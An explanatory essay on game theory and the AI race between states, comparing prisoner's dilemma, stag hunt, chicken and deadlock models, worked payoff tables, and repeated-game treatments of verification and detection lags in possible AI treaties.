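# Game theory, collective action and international agreements in judging the AI race between states

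## The argument that no state can afford to slow down, and the ideas needed to test it

In an AI race, states or firms speed up AI development because they fear that others will get ahead. Many people who consider advanced AI dangerous still believe that no government can slow its development, because rivals would carry on and take the lead. This argument depends partly on how much power AI will give its owners and how safely anyone can build it. It also depends on how states behave when no higher authority can enforce their agreements. Political scientists call this condition anarchy and have studied it for decades using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

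In late 2026, both companies and states are racing to develop AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, the United States and China. The leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and they compete with Chinese firms such as Alibaba. A government can regulate the companies on its own soil, but no comparable authority governs the race between states, so the claim that nobody can slow down is hardest to answer there.

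### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong form of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and progress speeds up sharply, to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. He thinks a lead of one to three years at that point could be as decisive as the technological edge of the US-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks that a lead of months might suffice if the explosion is fast enough, and that the leader could probably disable even a rival's nuclear deterrent.

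An agreement to hold back would then be vulnerable to what he calls "breakout", a breach that wins a decisive lead before others can respond. A government could gain an enormous edge by secretly starting a crash program, and each government would know that the other felt the temptation. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have overturned the balance by cheating. He likens a halt to AI development to both countries cutting their arsenals to zero, which would have allowed a cheat with a small secret arsenal to threaten everyone else.

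Aschenbrenner leaves room for an agreement late in the race. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years, use part of it for safety work if they must, and offer China a deal once it is clear who will win. China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. He calls a treaty fanciful while both governments still think they can come first.

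Weaker versions of the argument object only to one country stopping alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Aschenbrenner's argument also covers a halt that both sides have promised, as does a version by Hunter Ash, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes at length. A state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, and the threat to fire back deters attack. For those who fear superintelligence, Ash argues, building it and firing it are the same act, so a state that has kept its promise has nothing to retaliate with.

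### Five premises

The argument runs together five premises, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

One assumption behind the argument is that coming second is very bad. The gap between first and second place is called the winner's advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this advantage would be decisive in war only if AI brought a sudden leap in military capability and could defeat nuclear retaliation. The leap would have to be sudden because rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, a state can probably tolerate coming second.

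Another concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Both its likelihood and its severity matter. Unlike military defeat, it harms the winner as well as the loser, which Roussel and colleagues build into their model. Aschenbrenner accepts the danger, and wants a long lead largely because he thinks safety might require a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. But his conclusion holds only if governments fear coming second more than an accident.

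A government's fears depend on its beliefs, including its beliefs about other governments. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If that government regards the two outcomes as equally fatal, it builds. But the 20 percent is a guess about China's conduct, and a credible agreement that lowered it below 10 percent would reverse the decision. Aschenbrenner assumes that any government alarmed enough to want a treaty also sees what it could gain by building superintelligence. That may be right, though an official could well be convinced of the danger and doubt the gains, or the other way round.

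The remaining premises are that cheating would go undetected for long enough, and that nobody could punish it afterwards. Both depend on breakout time, which is how long a secret program needs to win a decisive lead. If breakout takes eighteen months, and the other side needs six months to discover the program and six more to respond, the breach fails, but it would succeed if breakout took only nine months.

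American officials had a similar dispute around 1950 over the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and neither could settle that by showing that the Soviet Union was racing.

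### Four games with warships

A game has players, who make the choices, and payoffs, which measure how much a player values each outcome, all things considered. If a government dislikes breaking its word, its payoff from cheating already reflects that dislike. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build new warships or refrain. The tables below show how each state ranks the four possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

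When two states each decide whether to act, it helps to write down all four possible outcomes. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favored building the railway. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the fourth possibility, that neither would build.

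#### Prisoner's dilemma

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B refrains (4 against 3) or builds (2 against 1). Building is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained. This pair of choices is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

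Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in nuclear strategy. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach the bad result. Reassurance is therefore useless, because A would still build even if it were certain that B would refrain.

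An agreement in this game has to supply enforcement, so that a state loses more than it gains by breaking it. A penalty that cut the payoff for building alone from 4 to 2.5 would be enough, even in a single round of play. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which A does best to show restraint if the other state does, but still does best to build if the other state builds.

#### Stag hunt

| | B refrains | B builds |
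|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers the stag but would rather have a rabbit than stay at his post alone. In the AI race, the game has two Nash equilibria, one in which every state holds back and one in which every state builds, and no dominant strategy. Some authors call it an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

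Here an agreement has to assure each state that the other will comply. Neither state wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, so inspection can be enough without penalties. But even unfounded suspicion can prevent the better outcome. Jervis describes a hunter who worries that another hunter misunderstands the situation or distrusts a third hunter. If he voices this worry, the others have more reason to leave, which gives him more reason to leave too.

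How much assurance is enough depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. Treat the numbers in the table as amounts, and let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will refrain. Then refraining is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should refrain if *p* is above one half. Now change one payoff at a time:

| Change to the table | A refrains if *p* is above |
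|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 4 | 1/8 |
| Refraining alone is worth −10 instead of 1 | 12/13, about 92 percent |

Katzke and Futerman stress the effect in the second row. They think an AI race is so dangerous that mutual restraint is worth far more than mutual racing, and infer that even quite imperfect verification could be enough. Jervis puts more weight on the harm of being exploited. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal takes the rabbit, even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what the other does. So in a stag hunt, Aschenbrenner's premise about second place no longer makes agreement impossible, but it can raise the required confidence above what any inspectorate could provide.

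#### Chicken

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build warships, and that if both build, the result is a war that ruins both. Either would rather accept the smaller fleet than fight that war, so each wants to build if the other will give way, and to give way if the other will not. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one state builds and the other gives way, and the danger is that each government waits too long for the other to yield.

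To avoid the collision, the parties need either a rule about who gives way or a procedure that lets both give way at once. They also need to communicate well enough that neither misreads the other. If they aim for mutual restraint, they must also deter cheating, because each would still like to be the only one with new ships.

#### Deadlock

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
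| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both states now prefer an arms race to arms control. They may want the ships for other purposes, or expect to win. No treaty can help, because there is nothing to agree on. Oye (1985) adds in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that one state with this preference is enough to rule out a bargain.

Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look identical to an observer. Building is the dominant strategy in both, so both produce two states launching warships. The games differ only in whether the governments prefer mutual restraint to a race. Since mutual restraint occurs in neither game, the conduct of a race is poor evidence of whether the racers would like to stop. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflicts between states, and Oye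 takes from him the advice to consider deadlock first. In a deadlock, arms controllers can only try to change what governments want. Oye says American negotiators attempted something like this in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, when they tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

In the opposite case, which Oye calls harmony, each side would refrain even if the other did not, so they need no treaty.

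### From games to agreements between states

States that want only safety can still end up in a race. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a navy also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but he adds that the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already at their mercy. Good intentions do not solve this problem, because a government cannot bind its successors to them.

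In a collective action problem, each actor's own incentives lead to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. With many players, the usual problem is free riding. Each citizen, for example, wants the country to have an army but wants others to pay for it. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the standard remedy as a state that levies taxes, but there is no such authority over states.

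Aschenbrenner asks how the climate treaties have gone, and calls climate a dramatically easier problem than AI. Climate is harder in one respect, because a climate treaty needs far more countries than can build frontier AI, and Oye expects cooperation to become more difficult as the number of actors grows. But Aschenbrenner has a point in another respect, because burning extra coal for six months doesn't give a country a decisive military lead.

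Defection in an AI race means racing, openly or in secret, when others expected restraint or had agreed on it. States may disagree about what counts as defection, although the tables reduce it to a choice between building and not building. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a statement of principles for détente in the 1970s but had very different views of what would breach it.

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a UN panel of experts that described it as the "collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring from verification in the strict sense. Monitoring is gathering data, which inspectors or satellites can do. Verification in the strict sense is judging whether someone has complied.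 Political leaders make that judgment, and they may have reasons to ignore a violation.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will deter a government from breaking an agreement only if it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He returned to the question of what follows detection a year later in "After detection—what?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, still regarded it as the fundamental question about compliance. Iklé examined four possible consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have held without the agreement, and measures that go further.

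Breakout would defeat the military measures in particular. A state that discovers the breach after the lead has become decisive cannot restore its position, and world opinion is unlikely to sway a government that has already won. If it discovers the breach earlier, it can resume its own program or threaten sabotage, and Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might even attack the violator's data centers before the work is finished.

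## One-round models: which game are the states playing?

The kind of game states are playing in the AI race determines whether a treaty could help and what it would have to provide. Several researchers have tried to identify the game by assigning payoffs to the possible outcomes of a race and working out the equilibria. In the simplest of these models, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

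### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

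A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, and each of *n* evenly matched teams wins one time in *n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain and loss balance, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety (*s* = 1) if μ/(*en*) is above 1.

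The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as raising its capability by half the full range.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

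Enmity and extra teams generally raise the danger in this model, as one would expect. Making every team's capability public generally raises it too, which surprised the researchers. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few if the runner-up is close. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than private information. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

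The finding about information has not held up well. In Armstrong's model, the slightest edge in score guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead varies how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In this model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. The first effect is usually stronger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. This is encouraging for inspection, which inevitably reveals some of each side's progress to the other.

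The finding about the number of competitors has held up better, at least for companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people in every kind of intellectual work. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

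In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot choose to stop. Even total safety only slows a team down, and some team always builds the AI. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse than a hated rival's victory. It therefore explains how competition reduces caution, but it cannot determine whether two states would both prefer to build nothing.

### A model with three numbers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a writer who teaches philosophy, adds the option of pausing. Two states each choose to pause or race. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. The first AI can defeat or prevent any later one, so the state that builds it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first. A winner that keeps control of its AI gets W and the loser gets −W, because the winner takes what the loser gives up. With probability *p*, the winner loses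 control and both states get −D.

| Outcome | Payoff to A |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 |
| A races alone | (1 − *p*)W − *p*D |
| Both race | −*p*D |
| A pauses alone | −(1 − *p*)W − *p*D |

When both states race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the risk of disaster. So each state prefers both pausing to both racing, and both racing to pausing alone. Racing alone beats pausing together if (1 − *p*)W is larger than *p*D, which means *p* is below W/(W + D). In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is above that threshold, it is a stag hunt.

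Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so W = 1 and D = 9. The crossover is then at a 10 percent risk.

| Risk of disaster | A races alone | Both pause | Both race | A pauses alone | How sure A must be that B will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | 100% |
| 15% | −0.50 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.20 | 63% |
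| 30% | −2.00 | 0 | −2.70 | −3.40 | 26% |

At a 5 percent risk, a state that races alone can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, more than the 0 it would get if both states paused. If its rival races, the state can expect −0.45 by racing too and −1.40 by pausing, so racing is dominant. At 15 percent, racing alone yields 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50, so a state would pause if it were certain that its rival would too.

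No government can be certain what its rival will do, so the last column matters most. Racing improves A's prospects by (1 − *p*)W whatever B does, because it gives A a chance to win if B pauses and an even contest instead of certain defeat if B races. Racing also adds an expected loss of *p*D, but only if B pauses, since the risk of disaster exists anyway if B races. If *q* is A's estimate of the probability that B will pause, A should pause when *q* × *p*D is at least (1 − *p*)W, which means *q* must be at least (1 − *p*)W/(*p*D). At a 15 percent risk of disaster, this threshold is 0.85/1.35, or 63 percent. At 30 percent it is 0.70/2.70, or 26 percent.

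The post partly answers Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the risk of disaster is "well north of 50%". His figure would be about right if a disaster were only as bad as winning is good. If a disaster is nine times as bad, a 10 percent risk is enough to create a cooperative equilibrium, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, a 1 percent risk is.

Even if that equilibrium exists, the states may never reach it. At a 15 percent risk, a government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at one half should race, even though it would much prefer that both paused. The rival is making the same calculation, so it has to guess how confident the first government is, and the first government has to guess at that guess. States that are already racing have a harder problem, because racing is also an equilibrium. If one state stopped alone, its payoff would fall from −1.35 to −2.20, and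 both get 0 only if they stop together.

The post assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, and notes that the crossover would be the same without this assumption. That is correct, since neither racing alone nor pausing together involves losing to a rival. But the assumption does affect how sure a state must be of the other side's restraint for pausing to be worthwhile. If domination by a rival were as bad as a disaster, so that losing had a payoff of −9 rather than −1, a state facing a 15 percent risk of disaster would have to be 89 percent sure rather than 63 percent.

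### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume, then racing is extremely dangerous.

War is one danger of racing for a decisive lead. Rivals may attack before the leader finishes, unless they can steal its research, in which case they keep pace and the leader gains little. Another danger is loss of control, since a system able to overpower any army could also overpower the army of the state that built it. A decisive lead would also require very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Finally, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. That would make a coup far easier, so an American project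 meant to defend liberal democracy might end it.

To illustrate, Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and pausing alone 0. With those numbers, a state should pause if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will pause too. Their confidence about imperfect verification comes from this low threshold, which depends on the illustrative payoffs.

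They also think a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both countries prefer not to build. On the three-number model, that is true only if disaster is much worse than victory is good. Their assumption that governments seek survival above all gives a reason to think it is, since a government with no wish to dominate others gains little from winning as such. If W is zero, any risk at all makes the game a stag hunt.

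But the same government would dread being dominated. Katzke and Futerman consider being at an adversary's mercy a worst case, equal to extinction. If W is 0 and both domination and disaster are −9, a state that sees a 5 percent risk of disaster should pause only if it is about 90 percent sure that its rival will too, which is far more assurance than one in nine. Their claim about the type of game is better supported than their claim about how little assurance it requires.

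They also suggest that two governments might only have to convince each other that they are rational. That seems too hopeful. Racing is the rational choice for a government that expects its rival to race, so two rational governments can still end up in the worse equilibrium.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar position by revising a payoff table in steps. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, as they think advocates of racing see it:

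| | Racing alone | Neither races | Both race | Pausing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They make the last change because being first may not be enough to dominate a rival. A state might have to be many steps ahead, and the rival can catch up through copying, theft or sabotage. A very fast intelligence explosion might create such a lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no government would hold the advantage.

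They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the final row, a state does equally well by racing or pausing if its rival pauses, and better by racing if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will pause still favors racing. To change this, mutual restraint has to be worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation brings large benefits of its own, which would break the tie if they are right.

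Other writers define the stag, the reward for cooperation, differently. Babic and Wong, in Fortune (2026), say it includes trade and avoiding mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. A government could accept their argument even if it thought loss of control far-fetched. It would then have a reason to talk to its rival, but not obviously a reason to stop building AI.

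At RAND, an American research institute, the prisoner's dilemma is still the usual starting point. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also models how returns and beliefs affect the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. When Root adds existential risks such as misalignment, cooperation becomes possible under some conditions. So the two camps disagree more about whether to include a shared disaster in the payoffs, and how large to make it, than about game theory.

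### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead, whereas the states in the three-number model are identical. Their model has four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes all. The harm from uncontrolled AI is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, and it can be greater than 1. The last variable is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When this uncertainty is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

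Each state pauses or races. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure that the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. Pausing carries no risk. Depending on the four variables, the states find themselves in one of four worlds:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because catastrophe would cost too much.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
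- **Trust:** this is the stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses, because it will probably win anyway and fears catastrophe. The laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake.

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how harmful uncontrolled AI must be for each world. The following figures are for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty.

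| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states are level | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur | above 8.9 |
| The frontrunner would win 88% of equal contests | below 1.4 | does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A laggard that trails this far has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause, and a 38 percent chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. It would probably lose if both paused, so it gives up little by racing. A catastrophe therefore has to be 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good before the laggard will pause too, compared with 1.6 times when the two states are level.

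Aschenbrenner's plan is to build a long lead and then offer China a deal. In the model, a lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. But his plan also gives China a share of the benefits, which makes the laggard more willing. If sharing reduced the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the laggard would match the pause at a cost of 2.2 instead of 3.6.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard's willingness to gamble depends on how hostile it is to the leader and how far behind it is. A weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A highly hostile laggard that is closer behind cuts corners to gain an advantage, and in that case, catching up lowers the shared risk.

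Greater uncertainty about the technology favors restraint, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning when it is less clear what it takes to win. If Roussel and colleagues' uncertainty measure doubles, the thresholds for two evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Two features of the model make a moratorium look easier than it would be. First, pausing in the model means developing with full precautions, so when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins the prize. A state facing an indefinite ban would also have to consider how much it values the world as it is. Second, a state that pauses alone can still win, which lowers the overall risk of catastrophe between evenly matched rivals from 15 percent to about 12 percent. Pausing can therefore be the best choice even against a racing opponent. In the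 three-number model, pausing alone prevents nothing, so it can be the best choice against a racing opponent only if disaster is certain.

Roussel and colleagues write that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, though they think it is growing as governments take the risk more seriously. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their account for general readers, distinguishes whether the conditions for a moratorium hold today from whether they can hold at all. They are answering critics who say that racing is always in a state's interest, so they only need to show that the conditions can hold.

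### Disputed payoffs

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and governments' conduct does not reveal them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares AI developers to cities that each drag a wooden horse through their own gates before an enemy can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

Some people would also dispute the assumption that disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. A commenter on the August 2026 post wrote that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If victory is as good as disaster is bad, the crossover moves from 10 percent to 50 percent. The author answered that most people in government do not think about life extension when they make such decisions. The commenter expects them to start around when they begin to take extinction seriously.

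Two governments may agree on how bad a disaster would be but disagree about how likely it is. Suppose A puts the risk at 15 percent and B at 5 percent, with W and D as before. Racing is then dominant for B. A would join a mutual pause, but if it understands B's position, B's skepticism is enough to make A race too, since A expects −1.35 from racing and −2.20 from pausing alone. Roussel and colleagues assume the same cost of catastrophe and the same level of risk for both states, and list differing beliefs as a topic for future work.

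A treaty could still succeed in this case, but assurance would no longer be enough. B expects to gain 0.50 by racing alone, so the treaty would have to threaten B with a larger loss for racing or offer it a larger reward for staying in. B would also stay in, without any penalty, if evidence persuaded it that the risk was above 10 percent. A government that wants a pause therefore has an interest in sharing what it knows about the dangers, even with a rival.

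A disaster may also be worse for one state than for another. Katzke and Futerman warn that superintelligence would concentrate power at home, which ought to alarm a democracy but might appeal to an autocrat. If B set the harm from a disaster at 4 while A set it at 9, B's crossover would be at 20 percent, so it would race at a 15 percent risk. Defenders of the stag hunt can reply that loss of control would threaten democracies and autocracies alike, because an AI able to defeat every army would leave no country sheltered. The reply works against anyone who expects AI to be that powerful, but someone who expects a smaller accident could still hope that it happens elsewhere.

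Deadlock is also possible, because a state that is confident of winning may prefer a race to a mutual pause. With a 5 percent risk and an 80 percent chance of coming first, racing against a rival is worth 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.12 to it, where 0.6 is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. That is slightly more than the 0 from mutual restraint. The rival expects −1.02 and would much prefer to stop. The favoured state no longer prefers to race once the risk exceeds about 6 percent, and even a state that was certain to win would prefer mutual restraint above 10 percent. The post's claim that deadlock appears only when the risk is low is therefore right, but a government that thinks the risk is low would be hard to persuade to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that form a deadlock in any single round and become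 a social dilemma only as risk accumulates.

Making AI safer can leave both states worse off here. If research cut the risk from 15 percent to 5 percent, the payoff from racing alone would rise from −0.50 to 0.50, and a stag hunt would turn into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that were already racing would be better off, at −0.45 each instead of −1.35. But two states that had been pausing together at 0 would now both be tempted to race, and would end up at −0.45 each. Stafford and colleagues similarly find in their own model that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, steps to make those technologies safer lose some or all of their benefit, because states respond by taking more risks.

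Another change to the assumptions, which the post's author considers in the comments, favors restraint. In the three-number model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but suppose the loser's can too. If both racers finish their systems and each system has an independent 15 percent chance of going wrong, the risk of a disaster is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, and mutual racing is worth −2.50. Pausing alone is worth −2.20, so each state should pause whatever the other does. This is an extreme case, since a winner with a working superintelligence might well prevent the loser from finishing. Still, it shows that the case for racing against a racer depends heavily on the assumption that a second program adds no danger.

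Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that situation unrealistic. In July 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier AI, leading models that anyone could download, and researchers moving freely between laboratories and countries, and concluded that no race to AGI was yet under way. Their main argument, which does not depend on that now dated description, is that a government that races gives its rivals reason to fear defeat and to conclude that restraint is hopeless, so it helps create the racing rival it fears. In a one-round game neither state can influence the other in this way, because each chooses before seeing what the other did.

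## Models over time: delay, secrecy and punishment

Governments develop AI over years, and each eventually learns some of what its rival has been doing and can respond. A state that expects a response may hold back even if racing would be its dominant strategy in a single round.

### Repetition and the detection lag

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma once each period, with no known last period. A state gets T = 5 (the temptation) if it races while the other holds back, R = 3 (the reward) if both hold back, and P = 1 (the punishment) if both race. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. This discount factor, set here at 0.9, can represent impatience or the chance that the game continues.

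Both states follow a rule called grim trigger: hold back until the other side races, then race forever. The detection lag, *k*, is the number of periods that a breach runs before the other side discovers it and responds. A state that complies gets 3 in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) = 30 in total. A cheat gets 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every period after that. Complying is at least as good if

δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

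The right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48, restraint holds with a lag of six periods but not seven.

| Detection lag | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 periods | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 periods | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 periods | 30.9 | 30 |

More patient states can tolerate slower inspectors. Restraint survives an inspection lag of up to thirteen periods when the discount factor is 0.95, but only three when it is 0.8.

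Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium. Restraint also breaks down if both states know which round is the last. Neither can punish a breach in the last round, so both race then. Racing in the round before therefore sacrifices no later restraint, so both race in that round too, and so on back to the first.

False alarms also reduce the value of complying. If an honest state has a 5 percent chance in each period of setting off the permanent race by mistake, that value falls from 30 to about 24, and the longest tolerable lag falls from six periods to four.

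Punishment deters cheating only if it arrives. Suppose that six periods of secret work win the race permanently, and that the winner keeps getting 5 per period. If the other side needs at least six periods to respond, cheating is worth 50 and complying 30. Patience no longer helps, since a discount factor of 0.95 raises these totals to 100 and 60. Faster detection would help if it left the other side time to respond before the breakout, but how fast inspectors can work is an engineering question. If they can't work fast enough, something other than punishment has to deter the cheat, such as a disaster that would also harm it.

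### RAND's race with an uncertain finish

Abraham and colleagues model a race that will certainly end, though nobody knows when. In their one-round version, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

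Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and a stag hunt, which the researchers call a coordination game, if it is less. For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* = 10 and a stag hunt when *c* = 20. In that stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure that its rival will too.

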